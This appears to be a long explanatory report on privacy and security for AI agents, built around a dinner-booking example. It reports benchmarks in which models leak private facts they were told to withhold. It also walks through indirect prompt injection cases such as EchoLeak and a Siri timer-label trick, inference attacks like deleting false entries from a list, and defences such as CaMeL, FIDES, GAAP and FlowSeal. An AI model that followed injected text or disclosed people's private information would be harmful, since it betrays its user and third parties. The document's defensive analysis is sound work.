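The agent starts with the user's calendar, contacts and chats. They show that Mike is allergic to Sichuan peppercorn and free on Thursday, where the other guests work, and roughly how much the user likes to spend. Suppose also that one of the guests is Mike's manager, and that Mike has told the user in confidence that he is looking for another job.

| Step | Private facts used | What the agent sends | Who learns it |
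|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an evening | The guests' free evenings | Nothing if the chats settle the date, otherwise a message proposing Thursday | The guests it asks |
| List the requirements | Mike's allergy, the guests' workplaces, the budget | Nothing | Nobody |
| Find a restaurant | The same | A search query | The search company |
| Book a table | The user's name and phone number, the allergy | The booking, with a note for the kitchen | The restaurant and any booking company |
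| Invite the guests | Their addresses and the plan | A calendar invitation | The guests and the email or calendar provider |

Private inference fully protects the second step and the model's reasoning during the others, but it cannot hide the search query or the booking from the companies that receive them.

The agent has the most freedom in the third step. It could send any of these queries:

| Query | What the search company learns | Drawback |
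|---|---|---|
| "Restaurants in the city centre with a table for six on Thursday" | The area, the day and the size of the party | The agent must download many menus and check them itself, and a menu may not list every spice |
| The same, with "no Sichuan peppercorn" | Also that someone in the party avoids it | It reveals one fact about a guest's health |
| Thirty facts about the guests and the purpose of the meeting | Diets, employers, relationships and possibly Mike's job search | Most of this has no bearing on the choice of restaurant |

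The third query is tempting because the best public models are often more capable than a private one. A developer who judges an agent only by its speed and choice of restaurant could easily end up with one that works this way.

Leaving out the guests' names would not make the third query anonymous. If each fact about a guest is true of one person in eight, and the facts are independent, ten of them together fit only one person in about a billion (8¹⁰). Real facts overlap, so ten of them would rule out fewer people. A relay that hides the user's internet address does not protect a guest whom the query describes in detail.

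### Which disclosures are appropriate?

A longer message is sometimes better. If the agent leaves Mike's allergy out of the booking, the kitchen may serve him something that makes him ill.

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a more useful test, which she called contextual integrity. On her account, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone gave it, not that it stays secret. Judging a disclosure means asking who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is sent (in confidence, for example, or only with consent). A change in any of these can make an acceptable disclosure unacceptable.

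| What the agent passes on | Recipient | Would it fit the terms on which Mike told the user? |
|---|---|---|
| His allergy | The restaurant | Yes, since the kitchen needs it to feed him safely |
| His allergy | The search company | Doubtful, since the agent can check menus itself |
| His allergy | The other guests, in a line explaining the choice of restaurant | It depends on how open he is about it |
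| His job search | His manager | No |

Encryption cannot make these distinctions because it only separates people who have a key from people who do not. The manager should receive the invitation but not learn about the allergy, which the agent knows about when it writes the invitation. A filter that blocked every mention of allergies would not solve the problem, because it would also block the note to the kitchen.

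The theory works best where people already agree on the norms. Patients and doctors have had a long time to work out what a doctor may repeat, but nobody has settled whether telling a friend something also permits the friend's software to use it.

### Over-sharing without an attacker

Apple's older Siri sent Apple more data than its tasks required, with no attacker involved. *AppleStorm* (Magid, 2025), a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, examined this data. When a user asked about the weather, Siri also sent details of the user's apps and music. One Apple server received information about active apps and messages, but Magid found that the features still worked when all traffic to it was blocked. CyberScoop reported that Siri sent Apple data from WhatsApp communications even when the request did not need it, and that this happened outside Private Cloud Compute (PCC).

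A February 2026 version of Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* lists contact names, musical tastes and the names of installed apps among the data a device may send to help Siri understand a request. Apple keeps this data under a random identifier that is not tied to the user's account. That protects the user from identification, but some requests, such as one for a weather forecast, don't need the data at all.

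With a language model, over-sharing also depends on what the model writes. *PrivacyLens* (2024) tests this by giving a model a simulated inbox or set of notes and a task such as writing an email, then checking whether the email contains something the recipient should not have. GPT-4 leaked private information in about 26 per cent of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39 per cent, even when instructed to protect privacy. The models did better when asked directly whether a disclosure was acceptable, and during the task they often made disclosures that they could identify as unacceptable.

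*CIMemories* (2025) tests a situation closer to that of an agent with a long memory. It gives a model more than 100 facts about an invented user and a series of tasks. Each task requires sharing some of the facts and makes sharing others inappropriate. The worst models revealed up to 69 per cent of the facts they should have withheld. GPT-5 revealed 0.1 per cent after one task, but its total rose to 9.6 per cent over 40 tasks. Running each prompt five times raised the total to 25.1 per cent, because the model leaked different facts on different runs. Telling models to be careful about privacy tended to make them share everything or nothing.

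When the other guests have agents too, the user's agent has to negotiate with them. *MAGPIE* (2025) tests this with 200 tasks in which several agents must cooperate while each holds private information that is relevant to the outcome. GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1 per cent of the sensitive information and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7 per cent, despite instructions not to.

These percentages are not directly comparable, because *PrivacyLens* counts the cases in which anything leaks, while the other two count pieces of information. All three use invented people. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so the rates may now be lower. The rise from 0.1 to 9.6 per cent is the most important result for agents, because a model can look safe in a single test and still disclose a good deal about its user over a few months of errands.

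Some over-sharing may also be deliberate, if the agent's maker profits from the data or a government requires reports. The benchmarks show that agents over-share even without either reason.

### When a stranger's text steers the agent

A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates the instructions from the material to work on. If a restaurant's page contains an instruction addressed to AI agents, the model may follow it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker puts the instruction in text the agent will read instead of sending it to the agent directly.

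Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a talk for developers, divides the results of an attack into two kinds. In "data poisoning", the agent takes the action the user wanted, but the attacker changes the details. For example, a dinner invitation goes to six addresses, one of which is a stranger's. In "action poisoning", the attacker changes the action itself. For example, the user asks for a summary of an email, and the agent instead opens a web address the attacker chose, with the email's text attached.

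According to the programmer Simon Willison, an agent is at risk when it has access to private data, reads content from people the user has no reason to trust, and can send information out. He had already applied this idea to Apple before he named the combination the "lethal trifecta". When the company postponed its more personal version of Siri in March 2025, he guessed in *Apple Is Delaying the 'More Personalized Siri' Apple Intelligence Features* that security was the reason, since Siri would read messages from strangers and then act in the user's apps.

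An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content that lets the attacker reach the model, and can send information out. If the agent can't send anything out, the attacker may still mislead it but can't collect the data. Arranging the dinner requires all three conditions, because the agent reads private chats, opens restaurants' websites and sends bookings and invitations. Apple's talk widens the third condition to any action with side effects, since an attacker may want to delete photographs or spend money instead of stealing data.

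### EchoLeak

The best-known case so far is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. Forough and colleagues describe how a single malicious email could make Copilot send out sensitive data without the recipient opening the email or clicking on anything. Copilot only had to come across the email while looking for material to answer one of the recipient's later questions.

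The attack put at risk any data Copilot could retrieve for that employee, which could include emails, documents and chats. Copilot was using access the company had given it, so the attacker did not have to break any encryption or steal a password.

Researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers. The fix closed one route by which data could leave Copilot, but it did not give language models a reliable way to tell instructions from quoted text. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the case to argue that developers have to assess the whole system around a model, not just test its answers.

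### How often do injections succeed?

How often an attack on an agent succeeds depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, using attacks designed to defeat each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time, although developers had originally reported failure rates close to zero for most of them. In the same year, Anthropic reported that attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.5, working in a web browser with the company's safeguards, succeeded about 1 per cent of the time, which it still called a meaningful risk. According to SecurityWeek, an attack on Apple's earlier on-device model worked in 76 of 100 tests before Apple added protections in iOS 26.4.

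Ordinary users would see lower rates than these, since most web pages contain no attack. The rates also describe models and safeguards that companies have since updated. But an attacker can send the same email to many people. If 1 per cent of attempts succeed and a million agents read the email, the attacker gains some control over 10,000 of them. That failure rate would be excellent for a spam filter, but it is much more worrying in a program that can read its user's private messages.

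OpenAI's lockdown mode, an optional setting for ChatGPT, restricts access to the web instead of trying to recognise every attack, because a web request could leak parts of a user's documents. An injected instruction may still distort an answer, but it has fewer ways to send data out. The restriction also makes the agent less useful. ChatGPT could still suggest a date for a dinner, but it could not check which restaurants have a table without live access to the web.

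### Does Siri AI reach the open internet?

Apple has tried to keep more of the usefulness by controlling the ways its assistant can act. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a demonstration at Apple's conference in June 2026, where a presenter asked Siri to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri took the match schedule from the internet, found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's messages, drafted an invitation that included the recipe and prepared to send it to a group chat. The demonstration combined private data, outside content and an outgoing message, much as the dinner would.

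Apple describes Siri AI as getting web information through the company's own search service rather than by steering a browser from site to site. Welch (2026) writes in *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* that Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, told reporters that questions about current events pass through an in-house system. That makes it harder for a stranger to lead Siri to a page written to deceive it, but does not rule this out, because search results still contain text that other people wrote.

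The search service also receives part of what the user asked. According to Apple's *Search & Privacy* (26 October 2026 version), Siri may send Apple the request "or a subset of it" when it needs the web, and Apple may store what it receives. Apple does not link the searches to the user's account. It uses them to improve its search results, which can include fine-tuning its search models, and it may send a small random sample to search tools for evaluation.

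These terms seem to conflict with Federighi's assurance in June that users' requests are never stored and never accessible to anyone. The two are compatible if he meant only the processing on PCC, which deletes a request after answering it. But when a user asks Siri for "a restaurant for six on Thursday, no Sichuan peppercorn", part of that request may go to a service with different rules. Apple may then hold a record of the allergy, depending on which words Siri passes to the search.

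Users can turn off the setting that lets Apple store searches to improve Search, but Apple still stores searches made through Siri if they have agreed to help improve Siri. They can also turn on a log of what leaves the device. Apple says the log covers requests to PCC and to outside extensions such as ChatGPT, but does not mention web searches.

For some image lookups, Apple uses private information retrieval, which hides the query even from Apple's server. In its terms for search, Apple doesn't promise this for ordinary questions to Siri.

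### What on-device control prevents

Siri AI finds private information through Spotlight, the search index on the user's device. Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*, notes that Siri and Spotlight now share one interface, so someone who pulls down the screen to look for an app also calls up Siri. Apple (2026) promises that the index and the "App Toolbox", the set of actions Siri can take in apps, work entirely on the device.

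This keeps the user's whole archive off Apple's servers, but the device still sends the pieces it selects as relevant, which can include messages, when a request is too demanding for the local model. Since Apple runs agents' most demanding tool use on PCC, the device may hold the index and carry out the actions while a model in the cloud decides what to do. An injection can still manipulate that model.

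Siri acts in other companies' apps through "app intents", actions that a developer has defined in advance, such as deleting a photo or setting a timer. An intent gives the model far fewer options than a web browser would. For example, a restaurant app might offer a booking action with fields for the date, the number of people and a note. An attacker cannot make Siri take an action that no app offers.

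The available actions are still broad. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence gets a second go* reports that Siri AI's access includes reading and sending messages and making purchases. An action that can send any text to any contact gives an attacker most of what they need to extract a user's data. The note on a restaurant booking, meant for details such as allergies, can also carry other private information.

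Apple's guarantees do not cover data in these services either. Under the February terms, an app's own privacy policy applies once Siri uses that app for the user. In Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), Apple's engineers similarly warned developers that PCC's guarantees do not cover data an app sends to outside AI models from companies such as Anthropic or Google.

### What confirmations prevent

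Before Siri carries out an action, Apple's software estimates the risk from information about the type of action and the current state of the system. If the risk is high, it asks the user to confirm. Apple's developer talk recommends such fixed checks as the baseline because developers can work out exactly what the checks guarantee. Apple also uses spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model will treat it as suspect, but acknowledges that an attacker may word an injection to get around the marking.

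Even a harmless-looking action can be risky. In Apple's example, an injected instruction could make Siri set a timer whose label contains further instructions. When the user later asks which timers are running, Siri reads the label, and the attacker's text enters a new, unrelated conversation. Apple's software therefore decides whether to ask the user for confirmation based on the situation as well as the type of action.

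Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents* describes a second protection, requiring the user to unlock the device before an action runs. This guards against someone who picks up a locked phone and talks to Siri. For standard types of action, developers can tighten this requirement but not weaken it. The requirement does not protect against instructions injected through an email that is processed while the owner's phone is unlocked.

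In the dinner example, a confirmation prompt could stop Siri from sending an invitation to a stranger, if the user notices the extra address. It would also let the user delete a line about Mike's allergy. But it cannot take back the search query the agent sent two steps earlier. If the software asked about every query, the user would probably soon approve them without reading.

Asking the user to confirm an action also doesn't protect them if software can forge the answer. The security researcher Guilherme Rambo found that an app on a test version of macOS 27 could forge both a user's request to Siri and the "yes" that followed. *Hey Siri, wer hat Ja gesagt?* (Ben, 2026), an article on the German site ifun.de, explains that the app could then obtain private photos and location data, and unlock a door connected to Apple's home system. Rambo reported the flaw on 31 July 2026. Apple fixed the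 faulty permission check before releasing macOS 27 and lists the flaw as CVE-2026-43736.

These measures make Siri AI harder to attack than an agent with an unrestricted browser and no confirmations. They do much less to prevent over-sharing, since the model still selects which facts to put in a query or a booking note. Apple tells developers that preventing indirect prompt injection is still an active research area, and that for now they should assess their apps' exposure and reduce the risk. Federighi said it was "very early days" for agents that carry out long tasks on their own, according to Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026).

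One Apple agent already works on the open web. In iOS 27, the Passwords app can replace a user's passwords by visiting each website, filling in the forms and saving the new password. 9to5Mac reports that it first asks for temporary permission to read one-time codes in Messages or Mail. It meets all three of Willison's conditions because it handles secrets, reads pages that Apple did not write and sends information out. But its job is always the same, so Apple can know in advance which secrets it needs and which site should receive each one. Arranging a dinner involves different facts and recipients every time, so someone or something has to decide what the agent may tell each recipient.

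## Can rules enforced outside the model limit what it discloses?

A model that has just read a stranger's web page is a poor judge of what the restaurant or Mike's manager may learn, because text on the page may be influencing its decisions. Information flow control (IFC) leaves that judgment to ordinary software between the model and its tools. The software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any tool call that would send data to the wrong recipient, regardless of why the model made the call. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1970s, and several groups have adapted it to agents since 2025.

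### Labels and how they combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a version of information-flow control in which every piece of data carries a two-part label. One part lists who may read the data. The other records whether it came from a trusted source, such as the user's request, or an untrusted one, such as a web page.

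When an agent derives something from two pieces of data, x and y, only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

A result that combines two sources counts as trusted only if both sources were. Suppose the user, Mike and the restaurant may read Mike's message about his allergy, and the user, all the guests and the restaurant may read the plan for the evening. A sentence that draws on both may go to the user, Mike and the restaurant, but not to the other guests. AgentCrypt uses the same rule when it encrypts an answer calculated from several records.

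The software checks the labels just before each tool call. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules for this check. The confidentiality rule lets data out only if every recipient is on the data's list of permitted readers. The integrity rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it.

A developer can require both rules or accept either one. If either is enough, data may go to someone who is not on its list as long as no untrusted text could have prompted the disclosure, on the assumption that the user intended it. Deliberately releasing data beyond what its label allows is called declassification, and the simplest way to do it is to ask the user. Accepting either rule stops attackers, but it doesn't stop a model from over-sharing on its own, as models often do.

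### Non-interference, and why an agent has to break it

The strictest goal in this field is non-interference, which means that private data has no effect at all on what outsiders can observe. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the user's data that differ only in their private parts, and let Out(d) be everything an outsider observes while the agent works on d. Non-interference requires that

Out(d₁) = Out(d₂) for every such pair d₁, d₂

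Non-interference resembles the guessing game for encryption, in which the adversary must not be able to tell which of two messages the challenger encrypted. Unlike a ciphertext, though, an agent has to act on the data as well as hide it. If Mike is allergic to peppercorn in d₁ but not in d₂, non-interference requires the agent to send the restaurant the same booking in both cases, so the kitchen never learns about the allergy. A useful agent must therefore break non-interference in places someone has chosen, such as the note to the kitchen.

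Costa and colleagues consider the full requirement too restrictive because it would more or less forbid an agent to send anything public after reading anything private. They settle for a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which requires that the steps the agent actually followed would have produced the same public output if the private data had been different. This stops the agent from copying the allergy into a search query, but the agent can still pick a different restaurant because of the allergy, since a different choice is a different sequence of steps.

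### Keeping outside text away from the planner

Labels tend to spread from a model's input to everything it writes, because nobody can reliably trace which parts of the input affected the answer. After the model reads one untrusted email, all its later output counts as untrusted. For example, an agent that opened a restaurant's website could no longer book a table there.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in March 2025, avoids this by using two models. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a paper about its authors' own system, describes the arrangement. A privileged model sees only the user's request and turns it into a program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and web pages and extracts the values the program needs. Each value carries a record of its source and permitted recipients, and each tool has a policy that checks this record before the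 tool is called. A hostile email can supply a false value but cannot add a step to the program. Girrens and Wang point out that the protection depends on someone writing those policies correctly for every tool.

Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL completed 67 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test set for agents under attack. CaMeL does worse when the right next step depends on the result of the last one, because it fixes the whole program in advance. Stanley and colleagues cite a success rate of zero on AgentDyn, which contains many such tasks.

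FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues published two months after CaMeL, shows the planning model results as they arrive but hides any part whose label would restrict the model. The model gets a variable name in place of an email's text, and can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text. If the task depends on the contents, a quarantined model can read them and return an answer in a fixed format. For example, the answer to "Is a table free on Thursday?" is a single bit. A policy can let that bit influence a booking because an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into it, although the page that supplied the answer could still give false availability.

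Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. But the checks made the ordinary agent much less useful. On tasks in the workplace chat app Slack, its success rate dropped from 93 to 20 per cent. FIDES recovered some of the lost usefulness by hiding text behind variables, reaching 48 per cent with the same kind of checks.

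A later design, *APPA* (2026), has the agent read sensitive material in a separate branch of the conversation, so the label doesn't disable tools in the main one. The new branch inherits the old one's label so that an agent can't escape its restrictions by opening a branch.

### GAAP and the flight check-in

CaMeL and FIDES both depend on the user's prompt being trustworthy and on the planning model behaving properly unless untrusted text reaches it. GAAP, which Stanley and colleagues first posted in April 2026, depends on neither and is designed to protect private data even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. The user builds up GAAP's rules over time, whereas the earlier systems rely on a policy that a developer wrote beforehand.

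Stanley and colleagues explain GAAP with the example of a user who asks an agent to check in for a flight. The airline needs details such as a date of birth and a rewards number. GAAP keeps these in a private data store on the user's machine, rather than in the prompt, and gives the model only their names, such as "date of birth". The model writes a plan in a simple language, with steps such as "look up the date of birth" and "send it to the airline". GAAP's interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan and labels each value it looks up with that value's name. If the store has no entry for something the plan needs, GAAP asks the user to supply the value or confirm a suggested one, which prevents the model from filing a social security number under "date of birth".

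Before the interpreter contacts the airline, it consults a permission database. Each row pairs one item of data with one recipient. After the check-in and a few later tasks, the database might look like this:

| Data item | Recipient | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | The airline | Allow |
| Passport number | The airline | Allow |
| Passport number | A friend's email address | Deny |

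If there is no row for a disclosure, GAAP pauses and asks the user, then stores the answer unless the user has allowed the disclosure just once. GAAP identifies recipients from annotations, which are short descriptions of what each tool does with its inputs. An annotation for an email tool, for example, names the addressee as a recipient. Annotations also specify what a service may send back, such as an airline that might return a passport number but never a password. Without an annotation, GAAP assumes that the service may return anything it has received.

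Later in the example, after checking in, the user asks the agent to fetch the airline's confirmation and email it to a friend. The confirmation may contain the user's passport number, although the agent never looked it up for this task. GAAP keeps a disclosure log of everything it has sent to anyone, so it can label the confirmation with the items the airline already has. It then asks the user specifically about sharing the passport number. A system without the log could only ask whether to forward a document with unknown contents.

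Unlike CaMeL, GAAP also lets the model plan again after seeing results. The first plan can pass selected results back to the model if the user permits sharing them with the company that runs the model. Every tool call in the new plan then carries the labels of those results. An agent that plans many times therefore accumulates labels and has to ask the user about more of its calls.

### What the tests of GAAP measured

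Stanley and colleagues assembled 20 tasks, such as ordering food, finding a meeting time and filling in part of a tax form, and 48 tools for the agent to use. They then ran seven attacks. In one, a file told the agent to make one tool call if the user's record showed diabetes and a different call if it did not, so an observer could learn the diagnosis from which call the agent made, without seeing the record. Another attack instructed the agent to use the stored social security number whenever it needed a phone number.

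GAAP blocked all seven attacks on every task. Each attack succeeded on at least some tasks against an agent with no protection. Five succeeded against an agent supervised by a second model, and five against Conseca, a system in which an isolated model writes rules for each task. The same group designed GAAP and the test set, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The comparison is more informative because it shows that model-based supervisors miss disclosures that a mechanical check catches. These privacy tests excluded CaMeL because it would have needed the private data in the prompt.

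GAAP modestly reduced the number of tasks completed. It finished two fewer of its own 20 tasks than the unprotected agent, did about as well on AgentDojo and did 10 per cent worse on AgentDyn. For AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the testers had GAAP assume that the user approved every disclosure. Some failures occurred because the model wrote instructions too early. In one case, it wrote a plan that ruled out repeating a checkout, but the shop then required a one-time code and a second attempt, which the agent refused to make.

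On the two public test sets, GAAP took an average of 188 seconds per task, compared with 28 for the unprotected agent, and its model fees were 2.9 times as high.

### Disclosing a secret by tidying a list

GAAP's diabetes attack shows that an agent can reveal a fact without stating it. Shim, Karim and colleagues (September 2026) study this kind of leak in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. They call a disclosure direct if the agent passes on the private information itself, and indirect if a recipient can work it out from a paraphrase, a confirmation or denial, or an action such as a selective edit.

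The attackers considered here only talk to someone's agent and use no prompt injection. In one scenario, an agent has access to a man's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife wants to know it. She shares a page that mixes true and invented entries about him and asks the agent to delete whatever doesn't match its records. The agent deletes the invented entries and leaves the diagnosis, so she learns which entries are true even though the agent has written nothing private.

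Shim and colleagues first tried three such attacks on an agent with written instructions to check the requester's identity, ask the man for consent and wait for his reply. These instructions had kept leak rates to 3 per cent or less against older attacks. They then repeated the attacks with their own system, FlowSeal, in place. The percentages are the share of private items leaked across 105 scenarios, each run three times.

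| What the attacker does | Written instructions | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the agent to fill in its section of a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Asks it to delete false entries from a list | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Emails it to reply only "completed", while a shared page asks for the details | 43.8% | 2.2% |

(The paper's text gives the last baseline as 38.5 per cent.) The instructions failed because the agent followed them only when it recognised a request for information, and none of these looked like one. FlowSeal registers the private records in advance, labels the agent's memory once the agent has read one, and intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something, so it does not depend on the agent recognising anything.

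Interception alone is not enough, because most of what an agent writes after reading a private record is harmless. When the recipient is neither approved nor banned, FlowSeal passes the protected records and the proposed output to a separate model, which labels the output "safe" or "blocked" without access to the attacker's messages. Shim and colleagues prove that no protected information reaches an unauthorised recipient unless this checker wrongly labels an output "safe", so the guarantee depends heavily on the checker. When they replaced it with a rule that blocked everything, the agent completed none of its harmless tasks. With a rule that allowed everything, the first attack leaked 24.9 per cent.

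FlowSeal completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks, close to the best alternative's 75.9 per cent. In a small test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, it cut the leak rate of the list-tidying attack from 34.7 per cent to zero. But it was too cautious when sharing was appropriate. When the person concerned was willing to consent, FlowSeal delivered the information only 32.7 per cent of the time, compared with at least 61 per cent for the other defences, largely because its agent asked for consent less often.

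Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES, but they argue that it would be vulnerable because the model enforces FIDES's policies. But Costa and colleagues describe a separate policy engine that checks each call.

### Who reads the approval requests?

Rules that leave hard cases to the user work only if the user reads each request. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve about 93 per cent of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests add up. This suggests that users get used to saying yes, a problem known as approval fatigue. The figure does not show how often they approve an attack, since most of the requests were presumably harmless.

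GAAP reduces the number of questions by saving users' answers. In a run of 100 tasks, many of them variations on one another, it averaged 1.5 questions per task, compared with 3.8 when it didn't reuse answers. For one task, the number fell from 57 to seven. But if a user carelessly approves a disclosure, GAAP will allow the same disclosure in future without prompting them again.

FLOWSH, published in November 2026, applies labels to the command line, where agents run programs whose effects are hard to predict. It tracks which files and websites a command uses and asks for approval only if the result would break a rule. It also stores the labels with the files so that they persist across sessions. On office-type tasks, Kim and colleagues counted 1.2 requests per completed task, down from 6.7 for a system that asked about every action it could not guarantee to be safe. On programming tasks,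 the number fell from 9.7 to 0.4. However, FLOWSH's task completion rate was 8 to 10 percentage points lower.

In 39 of 45 simulated attacks, the first approval request the user would have seen concerned the attack. That should help, since the user would not already have clicked through a string of harmless requests. But the tests used a perfect approver, who refused exactly the calls an attacker had influenced. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked whether real users decide better with FLOWSH. When the testers removed the approver and blocked every violation, no attack succeeded, but the success rate on office tasks fell from 88 to 59 per cent.

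### Where labels go wrong

GAAP's guarantee depends on accurate annotations. If an annotation for a booking tool leaves out the company that processes the bookings, GAAP never prompts the user about that company. Stanley and colleagues hope that volunteers will maintain a public library of annotations that anyone can inspect, as they do for widely used security software. The disclosure log is also incomplete because it covers only what passes through GAAP. If the user uploads a passport scan to the airline by hand, GAAP cannot later warn that the airline's reply may contain the passport number, although it will still prompt the user before forwarding the reply.

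GAAP does not protect anything the user types into the prompt, so a user would need to write "given my age" instead of "as a 20-year-old" to keep their age private. People are unlikely to keep this up in conversation. "Find somewhere for Thursday, Mike can't have Sichuan peppercorn" is the natural way to ask, and it discloses Mike's allergy to the model's operator without any label.

The dinner also shows how coarse a label can be. GAAP labels data from outside its own store by its source, such as a particular file. If it treated Mike's chat the same way, his allergy and his job search would carry the same label. The user would have to decide whether the restaurant may receive the contents of the chat, and a yes would cover both facts. GAAP could share the allergy and still block the job search only if the user had first saved the allergy as a separate item.

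GAAP also does not ensure that the agent does the right thing. An injected instruction could make it cancel the flight, as long as cancelling disclosed nothing new. Girrens and Wang give an example in which even the agent's steps are correct. On Monday an agent reads and stores an invoice in which an attacker has put their own account number. On Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice they discussed the day before, and it pays the attacker.

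The SPA system keeps the "untrusted" label on the stored number and refuses to use it for a payment. On AgentDojo, it reduced successful attacks to zero, but its label checks also cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 53 to 29 per cent. Many ordinary tasks require acting on outside information, such as a genuine invoice from a stranger, which gets the same "untrusted" label.

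### Choices, timing and refusals

If an agent opens one web page for each guest with a dietary restriction, the website's operator can count those guests, even if every request is identical. Tallam and Miller list this among the leaks that CaMeL does not block by itself, along with errors that occur only when a secret has a certain value and delays that depend on a secret. Costa and colleagues likewise exclude leaks through choices, timing and packet sizes from the FIDES guarantee.

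GAAP labels actions that depend on private data. If a plan says "if the user has diabetes, call tool A, otherwise call tool B", GAAP attaches the diabetes label to both calls and to every step until the two paths meet again. Each call is blocked unless its recipient is allowed to know whether the user has diabetes. A conventional filter that looks for private words in outgoing messages would miss this disclosure, because neither call has to mention diabetes.

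Blocking a call can also reveal information. If an agent tries to send a friend the passport number, GAAP blocks the call, and the agent contacts a different website in response, anyone watching that website learns that there was something to block. GAAP therefore lets the plan continue with an error message that carries the same label as the blocked data, so later calls that depend on the error also need permission.

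Timing is harder to control. GAAP does not hide when or in what order the user issues prompts, or the timing pattern of the agent's encrypted traffic.

### A guarantee, but not encryption's

GAAP's guarantee, like a cryptographic one, defines what an adversary can do and what it still cannot learn. The adversary may read everything sent to the model, dictate everything the model writes and run some of the services the agent contacts. Under the guarantee, it still cannot learn any private item that the user has not agreed to share with it. Unlike the protection provided by a filter that catches 99 injections out of 100, this guarantee does not depend on how persuasive the attack is.

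Flow rules can keep data from leaving the user's hands, but unlike encryption, they can't protect it afterward. Once GAAP lets a call through, the recipient has the plaintext and can do anything with it. The rules also work only while the software that enforces them is intact. An attacker who controls the user's computer can read the private data store without breaking any cipher.

Stanley and colleagues describe private memory and private inference as complementary to GAAP. GAAP treats the model's operator as another recipient of the user's data, and nearly half of its questions in the 100-task run were about sharing data with the model. If an enclave or encrypted computation kept the operator from reading that data, many of those questions might be unnecessary.

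The check has to run where software can see both the plaintext and its destination, so it belongs on the user's device or inside an enclave. On the device, it would also help against a dishonest server that computes on ciphertext and returns a tool call it invented. The phone would decrypt the call, find that the website has no permission to receive Mike's message, and block it. The restaurant or airline that receives a request can't see this check. It receives a valid credential with the request, but would need something like a signed permission to verify that the user authorised it.

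## Can cryptography prove that the user authorised an action?

A seller who receives an order from an agent cannot see the conversation that led to it, so the seller needs evidence that the user approved the purchase. This is a matter of authenticity rather than secrecy. A digital signature supplies part of that evidence, because verification with the public key fails if someone changes even one character of the signed text.

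### From access tokens to mandates

Most agents get their authority from access tokens. Under OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many "connect your account" buttons, the user logs in to a service and approves a list of permissions, called scopes. The service gives the agent a token that carries those scopes and usually expires after a set time. Scopes tend to be broad, so when an agent presents a railway with a "buy tickets" token, the token is evidence that the user once connected the agent, but not that the user wants this particular ticket.

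The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, uses permissions called mandates. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) likens them to the signed tokens common in OAuth, except that each mandate authorises specific actions within tight limits. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers how the user pays and goes to several parties, including the "credential provider", the company that supplies the payment details. Either kind is "open" while it only states limits and "closed" once it covers one finished order.

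The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the agent as a potential attacker. The user therefore approves mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. Companies that receive the mandates must check them with ordinary, predictable code.

### A train ticket for at most 80 euros

Suppose the business dinner is in another city and the user wants a train there on Thursday for at most 80 euros. Cheap fares go on sale overnight, so the user lets the agent buy a ticket unattended.

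1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for one ticket to that city "this week", and an open payment mandate for at most 80 euros. Both expire at noon the next day and contain the agent's public key, so no other program can use them.
2. The user approves them on the trusted surface, which has them signed.
3. During the night the agent assembles an order, and the railway signs it.
4. The agent signs a closed version of each mandate, which includes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the railway's signed order.
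5. The railway checks the checkout mandates and the credential provider checks the payment mandates.

In simplified form, each of them accepts only if

Valid(open) ∧ Valid(closed) ∧ h = H(order) ∧ now < expiry ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₖ

H(order) is the hash of the order the railway signed, h is the hash in the closed mandate, C₁ to Cₖ are the limits in the open mandate, and Valid means that the signature is correct.

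| What goes wrong | What happens |
|---|---|
| The agent orders a first-class ticket for 95 euros | The credential provider refuses, since the price exceeds the limit |
| The agent tries to buy after noon | Both refuse, since the mandates have expired |
| Someone changes "80" to "800" in the payment mandate | The signature no longer matches the text |
| Someone swaps the ticket after the agent has signed | The hash no longer matches the order |
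| The agent picks a train on Friday | The purchase goes through, since Friday is "this week" |
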